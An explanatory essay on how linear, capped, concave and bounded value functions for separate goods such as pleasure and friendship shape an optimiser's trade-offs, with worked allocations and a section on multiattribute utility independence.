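# Capped, diminishing and satiable value functions for separate goods, and whether they prevent extreme trade-offs

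## Why would an optimiser give up most goods for one?

In value theory, a value function f(x) gives the value that an amount x of some good contributes. The simplest is a straight line, on which twice as much pleasure is worth twice as much. Other functions flatten out. Each further unit may add less than the one before, or the total may approach a ceiling or stop rising once there is enough. The choice of function matters most to an agent trying to bring about as much value as possible. If there are several goods and each has a straight-line value function, the best plan is often to produce one and abandon the rest. Giving each good its own flattening function is a natural remedy, though whether it works depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

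### Goods that are good in themselves

An intrinsic good is valuable for its own sake, whereas money is valuable for what it buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. The questions end at an intrinsic good, which is simply good, with no further reason to give.

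Philosophers have long disagreed about which goods to count. Hedonists count only pleasure. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists recognise several goods, such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy, that are more than pleasant experiences or satisfied desires. A well-known reason for rejecting hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* retells. The machine would give its user any experiences they liked, for life, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. Hedonists have replies, but most philosophers who have written about intrinsic value have counted something besides pleasure. William Frankena's 1973 list includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and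 a good reputation.

In 1912, G. E. Moore thought hedonism absurd because a hedonist must rank a world of pure pleasure above a world with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty. Valuing those other goods too isn't enough by itself to prevent extreme trade-offs. If an optimiser adds up the values of separate goods and the value of one has no cap, a large enough gain in that good can outweigh the loss of most of the others.

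### The linear sum

Value pluralists accept more than one way of being good. Hedden and Muñoz observe in *Dimensions of Value* that pluralists have traditionally not sought a systematic account of how the separate dimensions combine into an overall ranking. The obvious first proposal is to give each good a fixed weight and add up the weighted amounts.

Take pleasure and friendship. Suppose that a unit of friendship is worth 3 and a unit of pleasure 1, but that friendship is harder to produce and costs 4 a unit, where pleasure costs 1. An optimiser (any agent or process that picks the option with the highest overall value it can find) has a budget of 100. If it spends everything on friendship it gets 25 units, for an overall value of 75. An even split buys 50 units of pleasure and 12.5 of friendship, for 87.5. Pleasure alone comes to 100. Writing s for the amount that goes to friendship, overall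 value is

(100 − s) × 1 + s × ¾ = 100 − ¼s,

so each unit of budget moved to friendship lowers the total by a quarter, the last as much as the first.

The optimiser gives up one good entirely because the slope of overall value is constant. Let the two goods have values v₁ and v₂ per unit, costs c₁ and c₂, and a shared budget B. If the optimiser spends s on the second good and the rest on the first, overall value is B(v₁/c₁) + s(v₂/c₂ − v₁/c₁). The slope, v₂/c₂ − v₁/c₁, doesn't depend on s. If it is negative, the best s is zero, and if it is positive, the best s is the whole budget. Economists call an optimum at the end of the range a corner solution. With twenty goods, everything still goes to the good with the most value per unit of cost, even if its lead over the runner-up is one per cent.

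This optimiser values a unit of friendship three times as highly as a unit of pleasure, yet it produces no friendship. Raising the weight on friendship doesn't lead it to produce both. At a weight of 4.1 instead of 3, friendship yields 1.025 per unit of budget, compared with 1 for pleasure, so the whole budget moves to friendship. A mixture is among the best plans only when the weight is exactly 4, and even then the optimiser has no reason to prefer it to either extreme. Anyone who wants both goods has to change something other than the weights.

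Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) reach a similar result on a cosmic scale in *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay. On a linear view, each parcel of resources contributes value independently of the others, so whatever is best in one parcel is best in the next. The ideal future therefore contains as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement yields the most value per unit of resources. They leave open whether that is a planet with a long history, a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or something else. A planet can hold many goods at once, so the repeated arrangement would specialise in one good only if doing so yielded more value from the same resources than any mix of goods.

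### Why ordinary choices hide the problem

Nobody today has to decide whether to give up most goods for one. The world already contains some of every good, and most decisions are made on the margin, about where the next small amount of effort should go. When an optimiser instead chooses among all possible outcomes, nothing guarantees that it will keep the existing mixture.

On the margin, one policy often serves several goods at once. To continue the example, suppose that a neighbourhood club produces 0.8 units of pleasure and 0.1 of friendship for each unit of budget. Its value per unit of budget is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, compared with 1 for pleasure alone, so the linear optimiser spends its 100 on clubs and produces 80 units of pleasure and 10 of friendship. An observer would think it valued balance. Then someone invents a way to make pleasure at half the old cost, which raises the value of pleasure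 alone to 2 per unit of budget. The optimiser's values have not changed, but it now spends its whole budget on pleasure alone and produces no friendship.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same kind of point about theories of wellbeing. Hedonism, preference theories and objective-list theories have fairly similar implications for how to improve lives today, because money, education and health are useful under all three, and because the objective goods people want mostly improve their experience too. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this agreement a contingent fact about the world. A civilisation that could design new kinds of beings could create bliss without knowledge or friendship, or satisfied preferences with little good experience, and the implications of the three theories would then differ greatly.

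Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, describes the same pattern in survey data on happiness. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when the question is about positive emotion, and African countries when it is about meaning. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Measures that agree in ordinary cases can have different maxima. Alexander thinks moral theories diverge in the same way but more severely, because one theory's ideal world may be abominable under another, not merely second best.

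Everyday judgement is also a poor guide to the shape of a value function, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. Someone whose value functions flatten and someone whose value functions are straight lines can agree about every small choice, provided that the slopes match at the current state of the world. Their agreement is no evidence that value functions stay straight over large changes.

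### The oyster and the happiness machines

Philosophers have tested linear value functions mostly with imaginary cases. In *Mill on Utilitarianism*, Roger Crisp (1997) asks the reader to imagine being a soul in heaven, waiting to be given a life on Earth. An angel offers a choice between two lives. One is the life of Joseph Haydn, who will compose wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, travel, and die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, with only mild sensual pleasure, something like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel has had trouble placing the oyster life, so it offers to make that life as long as the soul likes.

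If the value of pleasure is its intensity times its duration, added up without limit, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's. Suppose that a year as Haydn is worth a thousand years as the oyster. Haydn's 77 years are then worth 77,000 oyster-years, so 77,001 years as the oyster would be better. Many people reject this and say that no length would be enough. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being notes, are ready to accept that at some length the oyster's life becomes preferable, so the case doesn't refute a linear value function outright. Crisp points out that the same difficulty also arises for many non-hedonist theories that measure goods on one common scale.

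In Crisp's story, the oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first, so boredom can't limit the value of its life. Boredom would reduce the amount of pleasure, the x in f(x), without changing f itself. Anyone who uses a flattening value function to argue that Haydn's life is better has to claim that the ten-millionth bask adds less value although it feels exactly as good, which some readers will find hard to believe.

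On Crisp's reading, John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are discontinuous in value with others: no amount of the lower kind is worth more than some finite amount of the higher. A ceiling on the total value of the lower pleasure would also give this result. If the total value of oyster pleasure can never exceed half that of Haydn's life, then Haydn's life is better however long the angel lets the oyster live. A pleasure can also be higher than one and lower than another. Crisp would prefer the taste of a particular café's cappuccino to any amount of scratching an itch, but would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of the cappuccino. A low ceiling for scratching itches and a higher one for coffee would fit both preferences.

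In the second case, which concerns a whole civilisation, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss but without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list view, this future might lose almost everything of value. They give equal space to the opposite worry, that if only experience matters, a future of striving, friendship and understanding might waste resources that could have supported happiness machines.

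On their account, the danger is that people act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. A linear sum can lead to the same outcome in a less obvious way. A civilisation could have the right list of goods, with generous weights on autonomy and friendship, and still fill the universe with happiness machines because bliss produced the most value per unit of resources. A pluralist who finds that outcome terrible can't rule it out just by correcting the list or adjusting the weights, because the optimum would still be a corner solution. The remaining possible causes are the shape of the value functions and the way they combine.

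### Concave, bounded, satiable, satisficing

Writers often confuse the four terms that describe the possible repairs. A value function is *concave* if each further unit adds no more value than the one before, and strictly concave if it adds strictly less. It is *bounded* if it never exceeds some finite value, whether or not it reaches that value. It is *satiable* if there is some finite amount of the good, called the cap, beyond which more adds no value. The table lists five simple functions.

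| Value function f(x) | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | Concave? | Bounded? | Satiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 10 | 100 | yes, not strictly | no | no |
| ln(1 + x) | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.62 | strictly | no | no |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.63 | 0.99995 | just under 1 | strictly | yes, by 1 | no |
| the smaller of x and 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | yes, not strictly | yes, by 5 | yes, cap at 5 |
| 0 below x = 5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes, by 1 | yes, cap at 5 |

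The logarithm in the second row is concave but unbounded. It takes about 22,000 units to reach a value of 10, but it eventually passes every number, so an angel could still offer a life long enough to outweigh Haydn's. The function 1 − e^(−x) is bounded but never satiated. Its marginal value, the value of one more small unit, is e^(−x), which shrinks fast but never reaches zero, so an optimiser with no better use for its resources always has a slight reason to make more. A satiable function is always bounded, as the last two rows illustrate. The final row shows that a function can be bounded and satiable without being concave, since the first four units add nothing and the fifth adds all the value.

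*Satisficing* is a rule for choosing, not a shape for a value function. A satisficer takes any option whose score reaches a set threshold. With the original prices and a threshold of 70, the all-pleasure plan (100), the even split (87.5) and the all-friendship plan (75) all pass, and the rule doesn't favour the even split over the other two.

Where the flattening happens also matters. Suppose someone keeps the linear sum of pleasure and friendship and applies 1 − e^(−x) to the total. Overall value is now bounded, but a higher sum still gets a higher score, so the all-pleasure plan still ranks highest. Attitudes to risk change, but the ranking of risk-free outcomes does not. To make the mixture more attractive, the curve has to be applied to each good before the scores are added. Hedden and Muñoz give an example that takes the square root of each score first. A life scoring 49 for each of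 two goods then gets 7 + 7 = 14, while a life scoring 100 and 0 gets 10, although its raw total is higher (100 rather than 98).

Hedden and Muñoz defend a principle, Strong Pareto, that distinguishes strictly concave value functions from satiable ones. According to Strong Pareto, if one thing is better than another along some dimension and at least as good along all the others, it is better overall. A sum of square roots satisfies this principle, as does a sum of functions like 1 − e^(−x), because more of any good always adds value. A satiable function appears to violate it, because past the cap, more of a good doesn't increase overall value. A defender of caps could reply that extra pleasure beyond the cap is no longer better in any respect. That is a substantive claim about pleasure, and someone whose function is bounded but always increasing doesn't need to make it.

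### A claim about value or a choice of design

One reason to recommend a flattening function is the belief that value really has that shape. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill claims that near-duplicate lives and experiences add less and less value, and that their total value approaches a bound. The evidence for such a view is the usual evidence in moral philosophy, including judgements about cases like the oyster. If the view is true, an optimiser that keeps making copies past the point where they are useful is mistaken about what is good.

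The other person is designing an agent and wants an objective that won't lead to disaster. They may have no view on the true shape of value, or even accept that it is a straight line, and still worry that they have set the weights wrongly. With the earlier budget of 100, if friendship is truly worth 3 a unit, the even split is worth 12.5 less than pleasure alone. If friendship is truly worth 40 a unit, the even split is worth 550 and pleasure alone is still worth 100. A flattening objective that pushes the agent towards a mixture therefore works like insurance, because it gives up a little value in the first case and gains much more in the second.

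But the insurance argument needs more than uncertainty. Someone who maximises expected value on a linear scale would average the possible weights and then spend everything on whichever good came out ahead. If the weight is equally likely to be 3 or 40, the average is 21.5, and they would spend everything on friendship. To prefer the mixture, the designer must either distrust any such average or care especially about limiting the worst mistake. They can hold either attitude whether or not they think the ten-millionth bask is worth less than the first. Conversely, someone convinced that value flattens might refuse to build a cap into an agent, for fear of setting it at the wrong level.

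## What does an optimiser choose when each good has a cap or diminishing returns?

Suppose that pleasure, autonomy, knowledge and friendship are the only intrinsic goods, and that an optimiser has 100 units of resources to produce them. A unit of pleasure takes 1 unit of resources, a unit of autonomy or knowledge takes 2, and a unit of friendship takes 4. Overall value is f(pleasure) + f(autonomy) + f(knowledge) + f(friendship), with the same value function f for each good. If f is the straight line f(x) = x, each unit of resources adds 1 to overall value when used for pleasure, ½ when used for autonomy or knowledge, and ¼ when used for friendship. The optimiser therefore makes 100 units of pleasure and nothing else, an allocation of (100, 0, 0, 0) with the goods in the order above.

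The optimiser is working correctly here. *When Goodharting is optimal*, a blog post about reward functions, argues that some apparent failures of this kind are optimal. ("Goodharting" means pushing a measure so hard that it stops tracking its target.) On the post's account, people fear such results because they know something important about the rewards that they haven't put into the function. If they know that the hundredth unit of pleasure matters less than the first unit of friendship, they should change f to reflect that.

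### A cap on each good

The simplest change is to cap every good at 20 units, so that f(x) is the smaller of x and 20. The optimiser now spends 20 on 20 units of pleasure, then 40 each on 20 units of autonomy and 20 units of knowledge, which uses up the budget. The allocation is (20, 20, 20, 0), with an overall value of 60. Adding one unit of friendship would lower the overall value to 59, because it costs 4 and the optimiser would have to give up two units of knowledge. Friendship gets nothing until the budget exceeds 100, and it reaches its cap only at a budget of 180.

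The cap stops the optimiser from producing pleasure without limit but does nothing for the most expensive good. Below the cap, each value function is still a straight line, so the optimiser ranks the goods by value per unit of budget and fills each to its cap in that order until the money runs out.

A lower cap would have done better. One unit of every good costs 9 in total, so a budget of 100 fills all four goods if the cap is about 11.1. With a cap of 5, the optimiser spends 45, and spending the other 55 would add no value. With a cap of 30, pleasure takes 30 and the remaining 70 buys 35 units of autonomy and knowledge in almost any proportion, so (30, 30, 5, 0) is exactly as good as (30, 17.5, 17.5, 0). With a cap of 100 or more, the optimiser chooses (100, 0, 0, 0) again. Whoever sets the cap therefore needs to know roughly what the budget and costs will be.

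### The rule of equal marginal value

If the value functions are strictly concave, the optimiser doesn't fill one good completely before it turns to the next. Suppose that the last unit of budget spent on pleasure added 0.03 to overall value, and that one more unit spent on friendship would add 0.05. Moving a unit across gains about 0.02. As the budget moves, the marginal value of pleasure rises, because there is less pleasure, and the marginal value of friendship falls. The optimiser has a reason to keep going until the two are equal. At the best allocation, every good that receives anything has the same marginal value per unit of cost:

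f′(x₁)/c₁ = f′(x₂)/c₂ = … = λ,

where f′(x) is the slope of f at x, and c is what a unit of the good costs.

Autor's *Lecture 4*, from a microeconomics course at MIT, derives the same rule for a consumer who divides an income among several products. Autor subtracts λ times total spending from overall value and finds the point where a small change in any one amount makes no difference. This requires f′(x) − λc = 0 for each good, so the next dollar adds the same utility whichever product it buys. The number λ is the value that one more unit of budget would add, which Autor calls the shadow price of the budget constraint.

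If value is logarithmic, f(x) = ln x, the slope is 1/x and the rule becomes 1/(xc) = λ. Since xc is the amount spent on a good, the optimiser spends the same amount on every good, 25 each, and the allocation is (25, 12.5, 12.5, 6.25). The marginal value per unit of cost is then 0.04 for every good: 1/25 for pleasure, 1/(12.5 × 2) for autonomy and knowledge, and 1/(6.25 × 4) for friendship. If the optimiser made one unit less of friendship and spent the 4 it saved on pleasure, pleasure would gain ln(29/25), or about 0.148, but friendship would lose ln(6.25/5.25), or about 0.174.

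With logarithmic utility and weights that add up to 1, each weight is the share of the budget spent on that good. Raising a weight therefore shifts spending gradually, whereas in the linear sum, raising the weight on friendship did nothing until it suddenly moved the whole budget. Autor gives the example of a consumer with utility ¼ ln x + ¾ ln y, prices of 1 and 2, and an income of 12. The consumer buys 3 units of x and 4.5 of y, spending 3 on x and 9 on y, which are a quarter and three quarters of the income.

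With the logarithm, the unit of measurement also doesn't affect decisions. Counting friendship in months instead of years makes every amount 12 times larger, which adds ln 12 to every option's score and leaves their ranking unchanged. With the straight line, the capped line and the bounded function below, the choice of unit acts as a hidden weight, so "equal weights" means little until someone has fixed the units.

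The logarithm has no upper bound. A bounded alternative is f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10), which brings a good to 63 per cent of its bound at 10 units and to 86 per cent at 20. Its slope is e^(−x/10)/10, a tenth of the good's remaining shortfall from its bound. The optimiser equalises marginal value per unit of cost, so each good's shortfall is proportional to its cost. If pleasure's shortfall is s, those of autonomy and knowledge are 2s each and that of friendship is 4s. The amounts are then −10 ln s, −10 ln 2s (twice) and −10 ln 4s, and they cost exactly 100 when s is about 0.131. The allocation is about (20.4, 13.4, 13.4, 6.5), which costs 20.4 + 26.8 + 26.8 + 26.0 = 100. The goods reach 87, 74, 74 and 48 per cent of their bounds.

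That is close to the result with the logarithm, though partly by coincidence. The similarity depends on the 10 in the exponent, as becomes clear when a good is at risk of getting nothing.

### When a good gets nothing

The equality applies only to goods that receive something. A good can stay at zero if its first unit would yield no more per unit of budget than the others yield at the margin, that is, if f′(0)/c ≤ λ. Autor says this must be true of many products we don't buy. If the inequality is strict, the consumer would prefer to hold a negative quantity of the good, but can't.

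Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* gives the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the general conditions for problems with such limits. Each limit gets its own multiplier, like λ for the budget, and either the limit holds exactly or its multiplier is zero. A consumer may therefore leave some wealth unspent. With a cap of 20 and a budget of 200, the optimiser fills all four goods for 180 and has 20 left over, and λ is zero because one more unit of budget would add nothing. Autor's consumer never has budget left over, because he always wants more of something.

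If the value of each good is logarithmic, the optimiser never leaves any good at zero. The slope 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks, so the first small amount of friendship always adds more value per unit of budget than a little more of any other good, however much friendship costs. At a cost of 4,000 a unit, the optimiser would still spend a quarter of its budget on friendship and would get 0.00625 units for it.

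The logarithm's infinite slope at x = 0 is enough to make the optimiser produce some friendship, whether or not the value there is minus infinity. Relying on the infinite negative value would be awkward, because a world with no friendship but plenty of everything else would then score no higher than a world with nothing in it. The square root also has an infinite slope at x = 0, but its value there is 0. An optimiser that adds up square roots chooses about (44.4, 11.1, 11.1, 2.8), and it too would make some friendship as long as each unit took a finite amount of resources.

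Replacing ln x with ln(1 + x) removes the minus infinity at zero, but it also makes the slope there equal to 1, so the first unit of friendship yields at most ¼ per unit of budget. Pleasure yields more than that until there are 3 units of it, and autonomy and knowledge yield more until there is 1 unit of each. Those amounts cost 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so friendship gets nothing if the budget is 7 or less. With a budget of 100, the optimiser chooses about (26.3, 12.6, 12.6, 5.8), which is close to its choice under ln x.

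By the same calculation, friendship gets nothing under 1 − e^(−x/10) until the budget passes about 41.6. If the 10 becomes 1,000, that threshold rises to about 4,160, and autonomy and knowledge get nothing until the budget passes about 693. At a budget of 100, the optimiser again makes only pleasure, although its value functions are bounded and strictly concave. After 100 units, the marginal value of pleasure has fallen by less than a tenth, and it would have to fall by half before a unit of budget did as much good in autonomy.

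| Value function of each good | Allocation at a budget of 100 | Budget above which friendship gets anything |
|---|---|---|
| x | (100, 0, 0, 0) | none |
| the smaller of x and 20 | (20, 20, 20, 0) | 100 |
| ln x | (25, 12.5, 12.5, 6.25) | 0 |
| √x | (44.4, 11.1, 11.1, 2.8) | 0 |
| ln(1 + x) | (26.3, 12.6, 12.6, 5.8) | 7 |
| 1 − e^(−x/10) | (20.4, 13.4, 13.4, 6.5) | 41.6 |
| 1 − e^(−x/1000) | (100, 0, 0, 0) | 4,160 |

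A concave or bounded value function prevents extreme trade-offs only if the curve bends at amounts the optimiser can reach, or is infinitely steep at zero.

None of these functions protects a good that is missing from the sum. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about an objective that includes only some of the features people care about. If the objective always rises with each feature it includes, and every feature uses up a shared budget, then maximising it drives the omitted features to their lowest possible levels. In the example, an optimiser with logarithmic value functions and no term for friendship chooses (33.3, 16.7, 16.7, 0).

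Caps are an exception, because a capped objective stops rising once every good in it reaches its cap. If an optimiser ignores friendship and has a budget of 150, with a cap of 20 on each of the other three goods, it has 50 left over and no reason to take resources away from friendship. It has no reason to leave them there either, so caps help but don't guarantee that friendship keeps its resources.

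### Shaping each good or shaping the total

All the functions above apply to each good before the scores are added. Applying a strictly increasing function to the straight-line total T instead can't change the ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. For example, under 1 − e^(−T/10), the all-pleasure allocation (T = 100) scores 0.99995 and the allocation chosen under the logarithm (T = 56.25) scores 0.9964, so the optimiser still makes only pleasure.

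If the value function has a flat stretch, some outcomes that would otherwise differ in rank become tied. With the total capped at 50, the all-pleasure allocation and the logarithm's allocation both score 50, so the optimiser could choose either pleasure alone or the mixture.

In an example from Neth, the value of an outcome is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the feasible outcomes are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best outcome is an even balance, x = y ≈ 3.32. Neth then replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that is bounded above and below, and the best outcome stays the same. The balance comes from the constraint on feasible outcomes, though a reader who saw only the bounded version might attribute it to the bound. Each extra unit of happiness doubles 2^x, so it uses up more of the available 20 than the previous unit did, and the optimiser soon gains more by adding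 beauty instead.

The marginal rule also applies when costs rise, if c is the cost of the next unit rather than a fixed price. Rising costs can produce a mixture of goods even if every value function is linear. The four-good example has constant costs, so any balance in it must come from the value functions. In practice, rising costs and the value functions may both contribute to balance, and balance that depends on costs can disappear when technology changes them.

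Applying diminishing returns to the total does affect choices under uncertainty, if the optimiser maximises expected value. If value is linear in the total, T, a guaranteed total of 50 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. If value is 1 − e^(−T/10), the guaranteed 50 scores 0.993 and the gamble about 0.5. This makes the optimiser more cautious about the total, but it doesn't protect a particular good such as friendship, because the guaranteed 50 could consist entirely of pleasure.

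Applying a strictly increasing function to the finished score doesn't change what the optimiser chooses, so a good objective can be written in more than one way. For example, raising e to the power of the sum of logarithms gives the product of the four amounts, so an optimiser that maximised this product would also choose (25, 12.5, 12.5, 6.25).

### What would make it worth dropping a good?

The optimiser might also face an all-or-nothing offer rather than a budget to divide, such as a future with no friendship but far more of everything else. Whether it accepts depends on how much value the extra amounts of those other goods would add.

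Suppose that each of the four goods can contribute at most 1, and that all now stand at 0.9. Giving up friendship would lose 0.9, while the other three goods could gain at most 0.1 each, or 0.3 in total. No offer of those goods can make up for the loss, whether it contains a thousand units of pleasure or a billion.

Now suppose that all four stand at 0.2. Friendship contributes only 0.2, and pleasure alone could gain up to 0.8. The optimiser might even give up three goods for the fourth, since together the four contribute 0.8 and pleasure alone can contribute nearly 1. This can happen within the example. With the function 1 − e^(−x/10), bringing every good to 0.2 takes about 2.2 units of each and costs about 20. Spending 20 on pleasure alone yields 0.86. (The best use of 20 is about (9.5, 2.6, 2.6, 0), which also leaves out friendship.)

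The general test for added, bounded values is that dropping a good pays only if the others can still gain more than it contributed. If good j contributes vⱼ, and every other good i contributes vᵢ out of a possible bᵢ, then dropping j can pay only if

the sum of (bᵢ − vᵢ) over the other goods is greater than vⱼ.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient for dropping a good to be worthwhile. Take the allocation (20.4, 13.4, 13.4, 6.5), where friendship contributes 0.48 and the other goods together have 0.65 still to gain. If the optimiser stopped making friendship and spread the 26 it saved over the other goods, they would gain only about 0.26, less than the 0.48 lost, so it keeps friendship. But if someone offered it (40, 40, 40, 0), it would accept, even though that allocation has no friendship, because overall value would rise from 2.82 to 2.95.

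The protection also weakens as the list of goods grows, because more goods can gain when one is dropped. If all n goods stand at the same fraction of equal bounds, the bounds guarantee that no good is worth dropping only if that fraction is at least (n − 1)/n. That is 0.75 for four goods, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

Partial sacrifices are easier to justify than complete ones. With all four goods at 0.9, the other three can gain at most 0.3 in total, so the optimiser could accept a cut in friendship from 0.9 to just above 0.6, which is a fall from 23 units to a little over 9. This is a real floor, but it won't satisfy a reader who regards friendship as almost inviolable.

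Logarithms provide no such floor. Cutting a good to 1/k of its amount loses ln k, and multiplying an equally weighted good by k gains ln k, so the gain exactly offsets the loss, whatever the starting amounts. Starting from the logarithm's allocation, increasing pleasure from 25 to 2,500 offsets a cut in friendship from 6.25 to 0.0625. With unequal weights, growth in one good can still offset a cut in the other, but the ratios differ. In Autor's example, y has three times the weight of x, so an eightfold increase in x offsets halving y.

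An optimiser with logarithmic value functions will never eliminate friendship, but it will accept any smaller reduction if another good can grow enough. With bounded functions, it may eliminate friendship in a poor world, but not in a sufficiently good one. Preserving only a trace of friendship is not much of an ideal, so bounded functions seem to offer the more important protection in a world that is already doing well.

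### When can separate values be added?

Every result so far assumes that overall value is a sum with one term per good, but this can be false. Suppose that pleasure is worth little to a being without autonomy, as many people feel about the happiness machines that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. Then the rate at which knowledge should be exchanged for pleasure depends on how much autonomy there is, and no set of four separate curves can represent that.

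Decision analysts have worked out when the values of separate goods can legitimately be added. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* is the standard book on how decision makers can examine their preferences and make trade-offs between conflicting aims. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, defines the two main conditions. A pair of goods is *preferentially independent* of the rest if preferences among combinations of the two don't depend on the fixed levels of the rest. A single good is *utility independent* of the rest if preferences among gambles on that good alone don't depend on the fixed levels of the rest.

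*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes a strong version of preferential independence, in which trade-offs within any subset of the goods don't depend on the levels of the others. If an optimiser always knows what its choices will lead to, this condition is enough for its preferences to be represented as a sum of values, one for each good.

Gambles require a stronger condition, *additive independence*, under which preferences between gambles depend only on the separate chances for each good, not on how the goods are combined. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of plenty of both pleasure and friendship or little of either. Another offers an even chance of plenty of pleasure with little friendship or plenty of friendship with little pleasure. In both gambles, each good has a 50 per cent chance of being plentiful. If overall value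 is a sum, the two gambles have the same expected value however curved the value functions are, so the optimiser must be indifferent between them.

Many people would not be indifferent. Someone who dreads a life with neither good will prefer the gamble that always provides one of them. Someone who thinks pleasure is worth much more when shared with friends may prefer the chance of having both. Giving each good a more sharply curved value function doesn't capture either preference, because the curves cancel out of the comparison.

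If the weaker conditions hold, the range of possible forms is still small. Keeney's theorem covers three or more goods. It requires one good that is utility independent of all the others and that forms, with each of the others in turn, a pair preferentially independent of the rest. Overall value must then be either additive or multiplicative. With two goods, each utility independent of the other, the multiplicative form is

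u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂,

which is a weighted sum plus a term for having both.

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives a simple test for which form applies. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and k₁ is the score of an outcome with the first good at its best and every other good at its worst. The other goods have constants k₂, k₃ and so on, defined the same way. If these constants add up to 1, the form is additive. If pleasure and friendship are the only two goods and each scores 0.3 alone, the remaining 0.4 must come from having them together, and a sum would leave it out.

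Whether value functions are bounded also affects how they can be combined. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, consider utilities that are unbounded both above and below, as a sum of logarithms is. Under their independence conditions, either the additive form holds or preferences over some good reverse, so that more of it becomes worse. In the two-good formula, the benefit of raising u₁ is k₁(1 + k·k₂u₂). If k is not zero and u₂ can take any value, the factor in brackets is sometimes negative. Bounded value functions can avoid the reversal, so adding them needs a justification other than this result.

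Analysts check these conditions with real people. For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney worked with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He confirmed utility independence for two quantities, the percentage of requested blood that was unavailable and the percentage that went out of date, then built a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. Yntema and Klem needed a more general form than a sum or simple product, with eight scaling constants, to model how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel.

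Keeney thinks that the additive or multiplicative form may be a good approximation even where the conditions don't hold exactly, and that an analyst can use different forms in different regions. This advice is sensible for ordering blood or choosing a site for a power station, where the options lie within a familiar range, but harder to rely on when an optimiser can choose among all possible outcomes. A sum that fits ordinary mixtures of pleasure and autonomy may be badly wrong for a world with enormous pleasure and no autonomy.

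## Can one good without a limit crowd out the others?

The linear optimiser that funded neighbourhood clubs stopped producing friendship as soon as pleasure became cheaper to produce. With curved value functions, whether cheaper production or a larger budget lets one good crowd out another depends on the functions of both goods, not just the one that seems at risk.

### When one good becomes cheaper to make

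Take an optimiser that spends x₁ on pleasure and x₂ on friendship. One unit of resources makes one unit of friendship or c units of pleasure, so c is the efficiency with which the optimiser can make pleasure. Suppose that value is linear in pleasure and logarithmic in friendship:

overall value = c·x₁ + 10 ln x₂.

One more unit of resources adds c to total value if it goes to pleasure and about 10/x₂ if it goes to friendship. The two are equal when x₂ = 10/c. This level doesn't depend on the budget, so once friendship reaches it, all further resources go to pleasure. With c = 1 and a budget of 100, the optimiser makes 10 units of friendship and 90 of pleasure. With a budget of a million, it still makes 10 units of friendship. If pleasure then becomes a thousand times easier to make, friendship falls to 0.01 units.

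Friendship takes no more resources to make than before, but the optimiser now forgoes more pleasure by making it. Friendship declines because the advance favours one good over the other. If the same advance had also made friendship a thousand times easier to make, friendship would have stayed at 10.

The logarithm at least keeps friendship above zero. If 10 ln(1 + x₂) replaces 10 ln x₂, friendship falls to zero once c reaches 10. A bounded, concave function with a finite slope at zero also lets friendship fall to zero when c is large enough. Protecting friendship from pleasure therefore requires a ceiling on the value of pleasure, since a ceiling on the value of friendship does nothing to protect it.

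Diminishing returns on both goods may not be enough either. With c = 1, let overall value be

x₁^0.9/0.9 + x₂^0.5/0.5.

The slopes, x₁^(−0.1) and x₂^(−0.5), are equal when x₂ = x₁^0.2, so the optimiser makes 10 units of friendship when it makes 100,000 of pleasure, and 100 when it makes ten billion. Friendship never shrinks as the budget grows, but its share of the budget falls from a half, when there is one unit of each, to about one part in a hundred million at a budget of ten billion. If the population grows along with the budget, friendship per person may keep falling. Making pleasure more efficiently is worse, because it reduces the absolute amount of friendship. At a budget of ten billion, a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts friendship from 100 units to about 1.6.

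If both value functions are logarithms, neither good crowds out the other. A rise in c, like a change of units, only adds the same constant to every plan's score, so with equal weights each good gets half the budget whatever the value of c.

A bounded good even frees resources for other goods when it becomes easier to supply. Suppose pleasure contributes 100(1 − e^(−c·x₁/10)), which can never exceed 100, and friendship contributes 10 ln x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts spent on each and c is the pleasure produced per unit spent. With a budget of 100, the optimiser spends about 41 on pleasure when c = 1, 7 when c = 10 and 1 when c = 100. As c rises, it gets more pleasure (41, 68 and 92 units) and has more left for friendship.

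| Overall value | Friendship at c = 1 | at c = 10 | at c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c·x₁ + 10 ln x₂ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (c·x₁)^0.9/0.9 + x₂^0.5/0.5 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
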